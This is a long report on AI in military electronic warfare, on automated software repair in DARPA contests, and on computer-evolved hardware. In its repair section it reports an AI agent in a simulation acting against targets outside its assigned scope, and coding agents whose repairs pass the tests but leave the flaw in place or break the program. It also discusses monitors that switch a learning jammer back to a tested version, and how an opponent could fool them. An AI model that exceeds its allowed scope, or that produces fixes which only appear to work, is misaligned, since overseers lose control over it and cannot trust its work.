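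Withholding that information was good test design, because a system that had seen the signals in training could have passed by memorization. But Tilghman called the test a success without giving a success rate, and Lockheed did not say how many attempts the system made or how a conventional jammer would have done. Lockheed claimed that BLADE countered threats in "minutes, not months", but that speed is less useful against radars than against radios. Jamming a radio network after five minutes may still disrupt an attack, while a crew targeted by a radar-guided missile may have only seconds to respond.

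Tilghman said BLADE would move to one of the armed services but declined to say which. DARPA's *BLADE* page now lists the programme as complete.

BAE Systems and Leidos each led a team working on ARC. BAE said that in the second phase its system had countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test, in which the simulated radar reacts to the jamming. According to Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project*, the third phase brought BAE's total funding to $35.5 million and was meant to prepare the technology for aircraft such as the newest stealth fighters. DARPA planned a flight in 2018 against radars missing from the system's library, but does not appear to have published a result. It might have withheld either a success or a failure, since both would interest an opponent.

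### What flew in 2025 and 2026

In 2016 the researchers expected the technology to reach the battlefield within a decade. By late 2026 there was no public evidence that any air force had fielded a jammer that learns new countermeasures during a flight. Trevithick called such a system a "holy grail" of the field in February 2026. Secret programmes may be further along than the published ones.

Raytheon has built a module that identifies unfamiliar radar signals and fits inside a warning receiver already installed on more than 600 older aircraft. The company flew it on its own test aircraft and then on an Air National Guard F-16, running algorithms from three developers. The module warns the pilot but does not jam radars, though Raytheon's vice president for electronic warfare said in February 2025 that he was "looking at electronic attack" as a later addition. Raytheon was still negotiating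 a sale to the Air Force at the time.

An F-35 test called Project Overwatch added learning between flights. According to Lockheed Martin (2026), a trained model identified radar and radio sources that would otherwise have been ambiguous. On the ground, engineers labelled the new signals, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. Lockheed funded the work. Trevithick points out that nobody has said how long the whole cycle took, including transferring data off the jet and loading the new model. This test also involved identification, not jamming.

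The American programme closest to DARPA's original aim is an upgrade to the Navy's EA-18G Growler, a two-seat jamming aircraft. The upgrade includes Reactive Electronic Attack Measures, a function that uses machine learning to respond to radars that are unknown or keep changing. Janes' *USN's Next Generation Jammer aims to field digital-era electronic attack* (2025) reported that the function was still in development. In March 2026 the Navy gave Boeing a further $60.1 million for the upgrade. The work runs to February 2029, and JED's *Boeing Contracted for Beowulf MFA Development and Integration* (2026) says the money covers support for testing.

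Growlers jammed and attacked air defences during the seizure of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and later over Iran. Defense One's *Navy EA-18Gs over Iran, Venezuela show rise in aerial electronic attack* (2026) reports that AI is "said to be" a growing part of the aircraft's jamming, but this is weak evidence that any system learned during those missions. The Growler's new jamming pod became operational in December 2024, but its faster hardware does not show that it can learn. Hardware also limits what learning can achieve, because an algorithm can use only the signals that the transmitter can produce. For example, Raytheon had to start an engineering change to the pod to deal with a new high-frequency threat.

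In August 2026, the US Air Force awarded two small firms, Pacific Defense and Perceptronics, a 12-month contract for AI-enabled airborne electronic warfare, according to AirPro News' *USAF Awards AI Electronic Warfare Contract to Pacific Defense* (2026). In Europe, the German software company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced a partnership in 2023 to supply AI for electronic warfare. But RUSI warns in *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare is Critical for NATO’s Airpower Edge* that NATO members other than the United States have few airborne jamming systems of any kind.

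### Teaching the system the wrong lesson

A jamming aircraft can detect that a radar has switched off or changed its signal, but not whether the radar's operators have lost track of the aircraft. A radar may go quiet because the jamming worked, because its operators fear an anti-radiation missile or because a generator failed. The operators may also switch it off to make a useless countermeasure look effective.

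The effect on the system's estimate can be large. Suppose an effective response makes the radar change its behaviour 80% of the time, while after an ineffective one the radar happens to change 10% of the time. Before the first attempt, the system gives a response an even chance of being effective. If it tries the response and the radar changes, the chance becomes

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) = about 89%

and after three attempts with three changes the odds are 8 × 8 × 8, or 512 to 1, in favour. Now suppose the radar's crew also change its behaviour after 80% of the ineffective attempts. A change is then equally likely whether or not the response works, so it gives no information and the correct estimate is still 50%. A system using the old percentages would put it at 99.8%. If the crew stop pretending on the day of a real attack, the aircraft will rely on a countermeasure that does nothing.

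Conversely, a crew that has lost its target can keep transmitting as though nothing had happened, and the system may abandon a response that was working. An opponent might also use a spare transmitter to send signals that it never intends to use in war, so that the system learns to counter those instead of the real ones.

A radar crew that pretends to lose a target gives up some tracking, which is dangerous if the aircraft is about to attack. The crew also has to notice the jamming and know roughly which responses fail. They could carry out the deception more safely in peacetime, when patrols pass nearby and nobody is shooting. Keeping a wartime mode secret is easier still, because the crew only has to avoid using it. The possibility of such deception is inferred from how the feedback works. No publicly known case involves an opponent deceiving a learning jammer in these ways, and DARPA's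 short programme descriptions mention no defence against it.

A defender can make deception harder by using evidence the opponent does not control. In Niedzwiecki's example, the aircraft checks whether its own radios work, which is more direct than guessing what an enemy operator sees. Even then, the enemy could stop jamming for a moment so that the system credits the wrong defence. Against a radar, the system could wait for confirmation from another aircraft or compare results across several sites, but it would learn more slowly. If a fleet shares lessons, one misled aircraft could pass its mistake to all the others.

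### Testing a system that changes

Suppose testers run 300 trials of a jammer and see no failures. The true failure rate, p, might still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of 300 without a failure is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = about 0.99%

The same calculation for other numbers of trials shows how quickly the assurance weakens when there are fewer of them.

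| Trials without a failure | Failure rate testers cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits hold only for the version tested, under conditions like those of the test. A range that can run 20 trials a day needs 15 days to run 300. If the jammer changes every night, no version gets more than 20 trials, and testers can never rule out a failure rate of 14%. Combining the trials of 15 different versions does not solve the problem, because last night's change may have introduced a fault.

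Testers could instead treat the starting version and its method of learning as a single system. They would reset the jammer before each trial, let it learn through a full simulated mission and record whether it failed at any point. Three hundred missions without a failure would support the same limit of about 1% on the chance of failure per mission, even though the jammer ended each one in a different state. But the trials would take much longer, the jammer would have to start every real mission from the tested version, and an opponent could behave in ways the simulations did not include.

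Software can change faster than it is tested, even when people write all the changes. The Navy used to release new Growler software every two years and is moving to smaller, more frequent releases. In its report for 2025, the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, said it did not have enough data to judge the current version, and urged the Navy to finish testing that version before fielding later ones.

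The F-15's new self-protection system, EPAWSS, shows how hard it is to test jamming. It relies on mission data files written by an Air Force squadron, although its makers say it also demonstrated "cognitive" electronic warfare in a 2023 exercise. DOT&E's *F-15 Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS)* judged the system effective under the conditions the test ranges could produce but said its performance in modern combat was unknown. The flight data were inadequate for judging the jamming because the ranges lacked realistic threats and the Air Force had not collected comparison data from flights without EPAWSS. Ground and flight tests also gave inconsistent results, so thousands of laboratory trials would not fully replace flight tests.

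Secrecy also makes testing harder. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared ‘Effective,’ But Full Extent of Capabilities in Combat*, the Air Force limits some open-air tests because adversaries could watch them. The service still cleared EPAWSS for full production in early 2025. That may have been reasonable, since EPAWSS replaced much older equipment, but a jammer that rewrote its own responses would be harder to evaluate on the same ranges.

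### Limiting what the system can learn

Engineers can restrict a learning jammer to a list of responses they have already tested, so that it learns only which one to choose. Testing 50 responses 300 times each against a single type of radar would take 15,000 trials, a large but finite number. The restriction makes the jammer less adaptable, because it cannot create a new response if every one on the list fails against a new radar.

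A looser limit would let the system generate new signals but put a fixed filter between it and the transmitter. The filter might block signals on frequencies that friendly forces use. Testers could examine it thoroughly because it would not change, and it should take very little time to check each signal. However, it would block only forbidden transmissions, so a permitted signal that does nothing to the enemy radar would still get through. Tilghman seems to have had some kind of limit in mind when he said in AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare* that these systems could be autonomous "within the right constrained profile".

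Another option is to freeze the model in flight and let it learn only between missions, as in Project Overwatch. Engineers can then discard suspicious data and test the new version before anyone relies on it. The Air Force tried a similar schedule with a jamming pod called Angry Kitten, though people wrote the changes. AFRL's *New combat pod system wakes up with software updates during test* describes how programmers checked the first data files in a laboratory, then produced updates during the trial for the following day.

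If a system is retrained only after landing, the first aircraft to meet a new signal has no learned response to it. Testing adds to the delay. If retraining takes 10 minutes and a computer then runs 300 simulated engagements of one minute each, the update takes just over five hours. Using several computers could shorten this, but commanders would be tempted to skip the tests when the next flight was due in an hour. American rules on retesting changed weapons also affect how quickly a new version can enter service.

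The system could also learn in flight under a separate monitor that switches it back to an approved version when something goes wrong. This keeps more of the adaptability, but the monitor takes time to react. If it waits for three failed responses and each takes two seconds to assess, the aircraft spends six seconds with poor protection. A more sensitive monitor would switch sooner but would also interrupt learning after chance failures. If the monitor relies on the same observations of the enemy radar as the learning system, an opponent who can fool one can fool the other. The approved version may also have no response to the new signal that the system was learning to counter.

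For a jammer that protects its own crew, the safest approach today seems to be choosing from tested countermeasures in flight and learning between missions. This gives up the most ambitious part of ARC, which is countering a radar immediately when nobody has seen it before. Learning in flight is easier to justify for jamming radio networks, because a failed attempt is less likely to lead to the loss of the aircraft.

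### What the aircrew can see and change

EPAWSS shows an F-15 crew what a threatening signal appears to be and where it comes from. It can then respond by jamming or releasing decoys. DOT&E's public description does not specify whether the crew must approve the response, or whether the display shows which response was chosen. After landing, an automated debriefing system gives the crew more information, and DOT&E has asked the Air Force to make sure the information is accurate.

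The F-35 pilot in Project Overwatch saw the existing system's identification alongside the new model's. Showing both lets a pilot notice a disagreement, but the pilot must then decide which to believe, possibly within seconds. Lockheed has not published how often the two disagreed or which was right more often.

Tilghman argued that electronic warfare was a good place for autonomy because the AI does not control a lethal weapon, and a bad decision "can be corrected almost immediately". This is true of many mistakes in jamming a radio network, but less so when the jamming is meant to stop a missile, because the crew may die before the mistake is corrected. Jamming a friendly force's radios at the wrong moment could also get people killed.

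A short message that the radar is unknown, that the response is untested or that it does not seem to be working would help a pilot under attack decide whether to turn away or leave the area. A full description of the chosen signal would be of little use, because the pilot would not have time to analyse it. Crews have more influence before take-off, when they could choose whether to allow untested responses and which frequencies to protect. They would also need a way to return to the approved library in flight. On a Growler the second crew member could make that decision, but an F-35 pilot would have to make it alone while flying the aircraft.

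## Cyber defences that find flaws and write their own repairs

A cyber defender can copy its own program, change the copy, attack it thousands of times and discard it if the change fails. The crew of a jamming aircraft can't experiment as freely, because it can't look inside an enemy radar to see whether a signal worked. Software repair should therefore be one of the easiest jobs to automate and test among those Robert Work had in mind for learning machines. DARPA has run two competitions to find out how much of this work machines can do alone.

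### The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016

Finding and fixing software flaws was slow, skilled work in 2016. DARPA (2016) cited an estimate that flaws lasted ten months on average before someone found and repaired them. Heartbleed, which exposed about half a million internet servers to theft, lasted almost two and a half years. At the Cyber Grand Challenge final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven computer systems tried to do this work in seconds.

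Each system in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge received programs that nobody had analysed before. It had to find their flaws, repair its own copies and attack rivals that had not yet repaired theirs, all without human help. DARPA's archive, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, records 96 rounds in just over nine hours, or less than six minutes each.

The scoring discouraged repairs that disrupted programs. According to Communications of the ACM, the organisers multiplied the rest of a system's score by its availability, meaning how well it kept its programs running. If a repair raised the rest of the score by 50% but kept the program offline for half the round, the system would end up with 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original score, so leaving the flaw alone would have scored higher. Military networks face the same problem, since a repair that shuts down a ship's radar has the same effect as a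 successful attack on it.

Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million prize. It used symbolic execution, a method that treats a program's input as an unknown, like x in an equation, and works out which value would make the program reach a particular instruction. Mayhem led for most of the contest and won despite crashing more than halfway through, as Zurier reported in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (2016).

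Mayhem then entered a hacking tournament against human teams and came last of 15. Mike Walker, who ran the challenge for DARPA, had predicted this. He was more impressed by how quickly the machines had repaired software they had never seen. But that software was much simpler than what runs on a real network. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report by a team in the later competition, the 2016 contest used simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture.

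### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025

DARPA moved to real software in the AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran with the government's health research agency, ARPA-H. By then, large language models could read and write code. The systems in the August 2025 final worked on open-source programs such as Wireshark, which engineers use to inspect network traffic. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the company whose system came second.

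*SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), is the fullest account of the contest. The group includes members of the winning team and of the company that organised the contest. The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them newly written so that the language models could not have seen them in training. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to one. Seven teams reached the final, which lasted about 143 hours, and each could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

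A repair earned three to six points, depending on how quickly it arrived, while an input that proved a flaw existed earned one or two. The organisers tested each repair against the inputs that all the teams had found, and *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that they also checked the repairs by hand after the contest. A system that was wrong half the time lost only 6% of its points on that task. This left teams free to experiment, but the operator of a military network would want a much heavier penalty for mistakes.

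Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They repaired 43, or 68% of the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and repaired 25%. The average repair took 45 minutes. These totals combine seven systems, so a single system would probably miss more flaws.

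The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 such flaws and 11 repairs. All 11 repairs were to Java programs, and the six real flaws in C programs went unrepaired, according to CyberScoop. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, with repairs for 12.

DARPA gave the average cost as about $152 per task. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, this is the cost of one success, which might be a repair but might also be proof of a flaw, a verdict on a bug report or a set of linked findings. The teams spent about $359,000 in total on computing and language models. Dividing that by the planted flaws they repaired gives

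$359,000 ÷ 43 = about $8,300

for each. This overstates what one system would cost, because several teams often repaired the same flaw and the money also paid for other work. But $152 is probably too low as the price of a finished repair, and neither figure includes two years of engineers' time.

The final also tested whether the systems could run for six days unattended, and several could not. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points, almost 80% more than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to reliability. The second- and third-placed systems stopped making progress partway through, probably because Wireshark, which needed about a terabyte of disk space, overwhelmed them. Another system ran out of memory and never recovered. An attacker who knew of such a weakness could perhaps disable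 a repair system by overloading it, and then attack the network it protected.

DARPA arranged for all seven systems to be released as open-source software and, with ARPA-H, offered $1.4 million in prizes for building the technology into critical infrastructure software. Zhang and colleagues warn that adoption will be difficult. The systems ran on large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, while a small team of volunteers may need something that runs cheaply on one machine. Georgia Tech's OSS-CRS platform, which is meant to make the systems easier to run and combine, addresses part of this problem.

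### How a machine makes and checks a repair

A program that receives messages might have room for 100 characters but never check how long a message is. If an attacker sends 500 characters, the program writes the last 400 over neighbouring data, which may let the attacker take control.

Fuzzing, a common way to find such a flaw, feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, fuzzing alone exposed 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often had to follow a complicated format. Language models helped with the Java flaws because they could work out the format from the code and write a suitable input.

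The system then saves the 500-character message, sends it to the program again and records where the program crashes. Repeating the crash confirms that the flaw is real and provides a test for the repair.

Next, a language model receives the crash report, searches the code and proposes a change, such as rejecting any message over 100 characters. The system builds the altered program, replays the 500-character message and usually runs the project's tests to check that the program's normal features still work. If any step fails, the model gets the error report and tries again. All seven finalists used some version of this cycle.

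### Repairs that pass the tests and are still wrong

The model could also stop the crash in bad ways. It could make room for 500 characters, but an attacker would then send 600. It could also cut each message off after 100 characters without telling anyone, leaving the program to run with part of an order missing. Replaying the original message would not expose either mistake. The project's tests probably would not either, since the program had never handled long messages correctly and its developers may not have thought to test them.

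*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. Mruby translates a program into simpler instructions and then runs them. If a function receives 15 or more values, the translator should pack them into a single list, but a wrong number in its code meant that it sometimes left 15 values unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the instructions then treated an ordinary value as the location of a list and crashed.

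Mruby's developers corrected the condition in the translator. An AI agent, which is a language model that can use tools and run programs, instead added a check where the crash occurred. That stopped the reported crash, but a similar operation on another type of data still failed. If the first of the 15 values was a list, the new check accepted it and the program continued with the wrong values. In a fire-control program, an error like this could be more dangerous than a crash because the crew would have no sign that anything was wrong.

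Such mistakes are common. Zhang and colleagues gave two agents the crash information for all 63 planted flaws, and experts inspected the repairs that passed every automatic test. The experts rejected 20 of the 53 from Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and 26 of the 57 from a simpler agent built specifically to repair flaws. One repair to an image program produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Others stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, which left the cause in place.

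The two highest-scoring systems in the contest did better, but 16% and 21% of their submitted repairs were wrong. All the repairs submitted by Shellphish, a university team, were correct. Its system fuzzed each repaired program for another five minutes before submitting the repair, which may have filtered out bad ones. However, Shellphish earned less than a third as many points for repairs as the winner, partly because of technical faults, so its record covers fewer and possibly easier flaws.

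### What newer models changed

In February 2026, members of Team Atlanta gave the same 63 flaws to ten combinations of newer models and coding agents. The team's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) compares the results with those of Claude Code running a model from early 2025.

| Agent | Correct repairs, out of 63 | Share of repairs passing all tests that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
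| Claude Code with the 2025 model | 33 | 38% |
| Weakest 2026 combination | about 36 | about 40% |
| Best 2026 combination | about 45 | about 20% |

The best agent repaired more flaws and made fewer hidden mistakes. It made 45 correct repairs, slightly more than the 43 that the contest systems made together, but the comparison favours the agent because it was given an input that triggered each flaw, while the contest systems had to find the flaws themselves. Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

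The reviewers examined all 630 results by hand and found 145 repairs that passed every test but were wrong. The most common fault was an unintended change to the program's behaviour. In Wireshark, some agents made the subtler mistake of relying on the length given in a packet, which an attacker could set to any number. Having another model choose among repairs from three agents usually gave better results than using a single agent, presumably because a poor repair is easier to recognise next to a good one.

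In September 2026, Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents, including the top three systems from DARPA's contest, on 213 repair tasks. The best three agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of cases. When the researchers tried other inputs that exploited the same flaw, the success rate fell to between 75% and 82%. Only about half the repairs passed a further check that the program still gave the right results for ordinary inputs. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

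Agents would probably do better than those figures on everyday flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose cases where the cause was away from the place where the program crashed. They also altered the surrounding code so that agents could not copy a known repair. In an older set of public flaws, about a quarter of the agents' repairs had closely resembled the developers' own. Some of those flaws may have had one obvious solution, but the models may also have memorised the published repairs, which they could not do for a secret military program.

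A commercial study supports this. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) found that only 26% of large language models' repairs fixed the flaw without creating another fault. The models had received some incorrect information about the flaws, and 1Password sells security software and chose difficult cases, so the figure should not be read as a typical success rate.

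### Repair and retaliation

A faulty repair mainly harms the defender, who can often return to the previous version. Striking back may harm someone other than the attacker, because it means breaking into or disabling a computer that only seems to be the source of an attack. Attackers commonly work through machines they have taken over, so the address on hostile traffic may lead to a hospital or university whose staff know nothing about the attack.

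In 2014, Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, described an American programme called MonsterMind. He said it would detect and block foreign cyberattacks as they began, and could also strike back without human involvement. His description does not establish how far the programme got or whether it ever retaliated.

A hypothetical attack shows the danger. Hackers working for one country take over a hospital's computers in a second country and use them to attack an American base. An automatic system traces the traffic to the hospital and disables its computers. The hackers lose only the use of computers that weren't theirs, while the second country's government finds that the United States has attacked a hospital. The hackers may even have chosen the hospital to provoke that response. A human analyst could make the same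 mistake, but would have a chance to look up who owned the IP address and ask the country's authorities for help.

Blocking the traffic carries less risk because an operator can restore a wrongly blocked connection once someone notices, but may be unable to restore a hospital's damaged records. An attacker could still abuse blocking, for instance by sending hostile messages through an ally's network so that the defence cuts off communication with that ally.

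The Cyber Grand Challenge avoided this problem because its machines attacked one another inside a closed network, where every target belonged to a known opponent. Success there is little evidence that a machine can identify an attacker on the internet. DARPA's later contest did not score attacks on opponents.

An agent permitted only to defend may also exceed that permission. The UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that an AI agent in a simulation had acted against targets outside its assigned scope. A written instruction to stay inside the network is therefore a weak safeguard for a repair system. A separate barrier that blocks the system's connections to outside computers would be stronger, provided the system cannot change the barrier. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber tools, so the Pentagon would need other rules for automatic retaliation.

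### Military networks and the Pentagon's 2026 instruction

No armed force has publicly reported letting an AI system write and install its own repairs on a working network. The published American documents describe a process in which software looks for problems and people approve the changes. Classified networks, or the cyber protection planned for Golden Dome, may use more automation.

The main rules are in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (DoW), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The instruction has been in force since 8 September 2026. It requires the department's organisations to monitor the software on their networks continuously for flaws and to build automatic security scans into software development. It also calls for ways to return to an earlier version after a failure. These requirements do not show how many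 networks already meet them.

The instruction encourages programmers to use AI but states that "AI-generated code will be considered unverified input". Even code from an approved tool must go through much the same review and security testing as code that a person wrote. Developers remain fully accountable for the code. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this as a hint that staff could be held responsible if something goes wrong.

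A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to security or safety. This would include changes to how a network checks passwords or how an aircraft's software controls its engine, but probably not a change to the colour of a button on an office website. Most repairs of serious flaws affect security, so the rule requires human approval for much of the work that DARPA's contests automated.

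If a system found a flaw in a base's login software at 2 a.m., it could write a repair and test it on a copy, but it would have to wait for someone's approval before installing it. Meanwhile, it could block suspicious connections under settings people had already approved, because that would not involve new code. A commander might want to approve all future repairs in advance, but this would be hard to reconcile with a rule requiring human review of the changes.

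The instruction exempts research and prototype software until it moves into acquisition or operational use. DARPA can keep experimenting with systems that repair themselves without approval, but a unit wanting to put one on a working network would have to follow the instruction.

Programmers also must not enter non-public code into a generative AI service unless the service is approved and runs on the department's own information systems. The model that does best in a public test may not be available on a military network, so the test may overstate what military programmers can achieve. The department must also keep a record of the models and versions that helped produce its software. If investigators later found that one model often made a certain mistake, this record would help them find other programs that might contain it.

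### Whether reviewers can keep up

Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how long a careful review takes. Checking the 53 repairs from Claude Code took one person-week. Assuming a 40-hour week,

40 hours ÷ 53 repairs = about 45 minutes per repair

which happens to match the average time the contest systems took to submit one. But machines do not stop after eight hours. A system that produced a repair every 45 minutes would make 32 a day, enough to keep three reviewers busy full time. Running ten such systems would require 30 reviewers. The reviewers in the experiment also had an easier job than most, because they were checking repairs to flaws that the contest's organisers had planted and documented.

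Open-source projects already have this problem. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) describes how the company used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to look for flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had been repaired. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The number of repairs was low partly because many of the reports were recent. All these figures come from Anthropic and concern its own product.

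Companies that repaired their own code fixed flaws faster than open-source projects did. Anthropic says the companies used another of its models to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and it attributes the difference largely to open-source projects' reliance on volunteers. An armed force would be closer to the companies' position if it had the source code and employed people who understood it, but it may have neither for old software that the contractor no longer maintains.

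The Pentagon's rules on AI-generated code set no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many changes one person may approve in a day. A reviewer with 32 repairs waiting could glance at each one, approve it, and still appear to comply. Reviewers would be tempted to do this because most of the repairs would be good. If 20 of every 100 repairs that pass the tests are wrong and a hurried reviewer catches half of those 20, about 11% of the approved repairs (10 of 90) will be wrong.

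Better automatic checks would save reviewers' time. Trying several attacks on the same flaw and then comparing the program's ordinary results, as Shen and colleagues did, would reject many bad repairs before a person saw them. If this removed half of the 20 wrong repairs and the reviewer again caught half of the rest, 5 would remain among 85, or about 6%. The benefit would be smaller if the mistakes the checks missed were also the hardest for people to notice. Shen and colleagues also compared each program with a version that had already been correctly repaired, which a defender facing a new flaw does not have. The defender could instead compare the repaired program with the unrepaired one, using inputs that do not trigger the flaw.

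Most reviews do not need to happen at machine speed. If a routine scan finds a flaw that nobody seems to be exploiting, the repair can usually wait until a qualified person has read it. During an attack, the operator may be able to disconnect the affected program while someone reviews the repair. Disconnection is acceptable for a payroll system but much harder for a program that an air defence battery needs to fire. For such programs, commanders would need to have a tested backup ready or accept the risk of running the flawed version during the review.

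## Equipment designed by algorithms

Unlike a software repair, a new antenna or wing has to be built before engineers can physically test it. They therefore use software to try thousands of designs in a simulator, and build only a few of the best. Armed forces hope this will give them new equipment in months instead of years, but it can also produce parts that work for reasons nobody can explain.

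### From a goal to a finished part

People first state a goal and some limits. For a small drone, the goal might be to stay in the air as long as possible, with a weight limit of 2 kg and wings that fit in a carrying case. Software then generates a batch of designs, often at random, and a simulator estimates how each would perform. The software scores each design, keeps the best ones, makes small random changes to them and scores the new versions. A program that repeats this cycle is called an evolutionary algorithm. When the scores stop improving, people choose a design, build it and test it.

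A detailed simulator may be too slow to score thousands of designs. Engineers can instead run it on a sample of the designs and train a model, called a surrogate, on the results. The surrogate estimates a new design's performance almost immediately. Engineers can also train a model to propose promising designs directly.

The choice of score can change which design wins. Suppose one drone flies for 40 minutes with a 1 kg load and another flies for 55 minutes with a 0.5 kg load. If the score is one point per minute plus 20 points per kilogram, the longer-flying drone wins by 65 to 60. At 40 points per kilogram, the drone with the heavier load wins by 80 to 75. The algorithm cannot determine which score is right, because that depends on what the unit needs to carry.

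### NASA's antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission put three small satellites into orbit on 22 March 2006, carrying a computer-designed antenna that looked like a bent paper clip. Jason Lohn, a computer scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, explained in SpaceRef's *‘Borg’ Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna* that his team entered the antenna's required performance into a program. The program kept the designs that came closest and varied them until one met the specification.

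According to NASA's summary, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team used two evolutionary algorithms, which described the antenna's shape and scored it in different ways. Engineers built the best antenna from each. While they were testing these for flight, the mission's requirements changed. The team changed little except the scoring, and within a month it had built and tested prototypes of two new designs. NASA approved one of them for the mission. The summary describes it as the first known computer-evolved hardware in space.

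The quick redesign is probably more useful to an armed force than the odd shape. Lohn said the software worked much faster than any person could have, though he was describing his own team's work. An antenna is also a favourable case for this method because it has no moving parts or software, physicists have known the equations that govern it since the nineteenth century, and engineers can measure its signal in every direction before launch.

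### A circuit that depended on its chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes work at the University of Sussex with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can rewrite. Thompson's algorithm loaded each candidate circuit onto a real chip and measured what it did instead of simulating it.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 of the chip's cells but had no clock to time the tones. Without a clock, the task was hard because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while even the faster tone takes 100,000 nanoseconds to complete a cycle. A string of 1,800 ones and zeros set the connections, so the number of possible settings has 542 digits.

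The algorithm started with 50 random strings. It tested each circuit on ten half-second tones and scored the difference between the average output for the two frequencies. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. To make the other 49, it combined and mutated strings from the current generation, favouring those with high scores. The final circuit came after 5,000 generations, and the testing alone took

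50 circuits × 5,000 generations × 5 seconds = 1,250,000 seconds

or about two weeks. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. By generation 220 the best one was more or less copying its input to its output, and by about generation 4,100 it worked perfectly.

The finished circuit used only 32 cells, and Thompson could not fully explain how it worked. Some of the cells were not connected to the output, even indirectly, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them at a constant value. He suspected they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but began to make errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the same design onto another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%.

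Researchers later found that the circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model. They could not reproduce its behaviour in a simulation or by building it from separate components. The algorithm had scored circuits on one chip in one room, so it did not select for circuits that would work anywhere else.

Before the run, Thompson built the test electronics, chose the tones and reworked the scoring. He wrote that the run itself took no human time, because he was busy with another project. Earlier experiments failed because the score counted only whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements. Another scoring formula slightly rewarded circuits that simply passed the input through, and the search got stuck on them until he changed the formula to give them a score of zero.

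### Princeton's wireless chips

At the end of 2024, Emir Ali Karahan and colleagues at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a faster method for designing the tiny metal structures that guide and filter signals in a wireless chip. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes how they represented each structure as a grid of up to 25 by 25 black and white pixels. A 25-by-25 grid has 2^625 possible patterns, a number with 189 digits.

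The researchers first simulated many patterns and trained neural networks to predict a pattern's electromagnetic behaviour. They then generated 4,000 random patterns, used a network to predict how each would behave, selected those whose predicted behaviour was closest to what they wanted, and altered these to make the next 4,000. This method took about six minutes to design a structure 0.3 mm across, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. The six minutes presumably exclude the time spent training the network, which is worthwhile only if engineers use the network for many designs.

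The team manufactured a few of the designs, which performed much as the network had predicted. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, said that the structures look random and that "humans cannot really understand them", according to Wireless Design Online's *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025). He also said that the AI can produce faulty arrangements, which human designers still have to correct. Designing a whole chip this way remained a task for future research. Princeton University (2025) announced in August that it would lead a larger American effort to design wireless chips with AI.

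Engineers understand these chips better than the Sussex circuit. Nobody can say what each patch of metal is for, but engineers can use a standard simulator to calculate how the whole structure will behave. For the Sussex circuit, they had no explanation of the parts and no simulation that matched the circuit's behaviour.

With partial funding from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, a Florida team designed a microwave power splitter by specifying the desired behaviour and computing a shape to produce it (FAMU-FSU College of Engineering, *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design*). Radars and radios use such splitters to divide a signal between several paths.

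### DARPA's design programme for uncrewed craft

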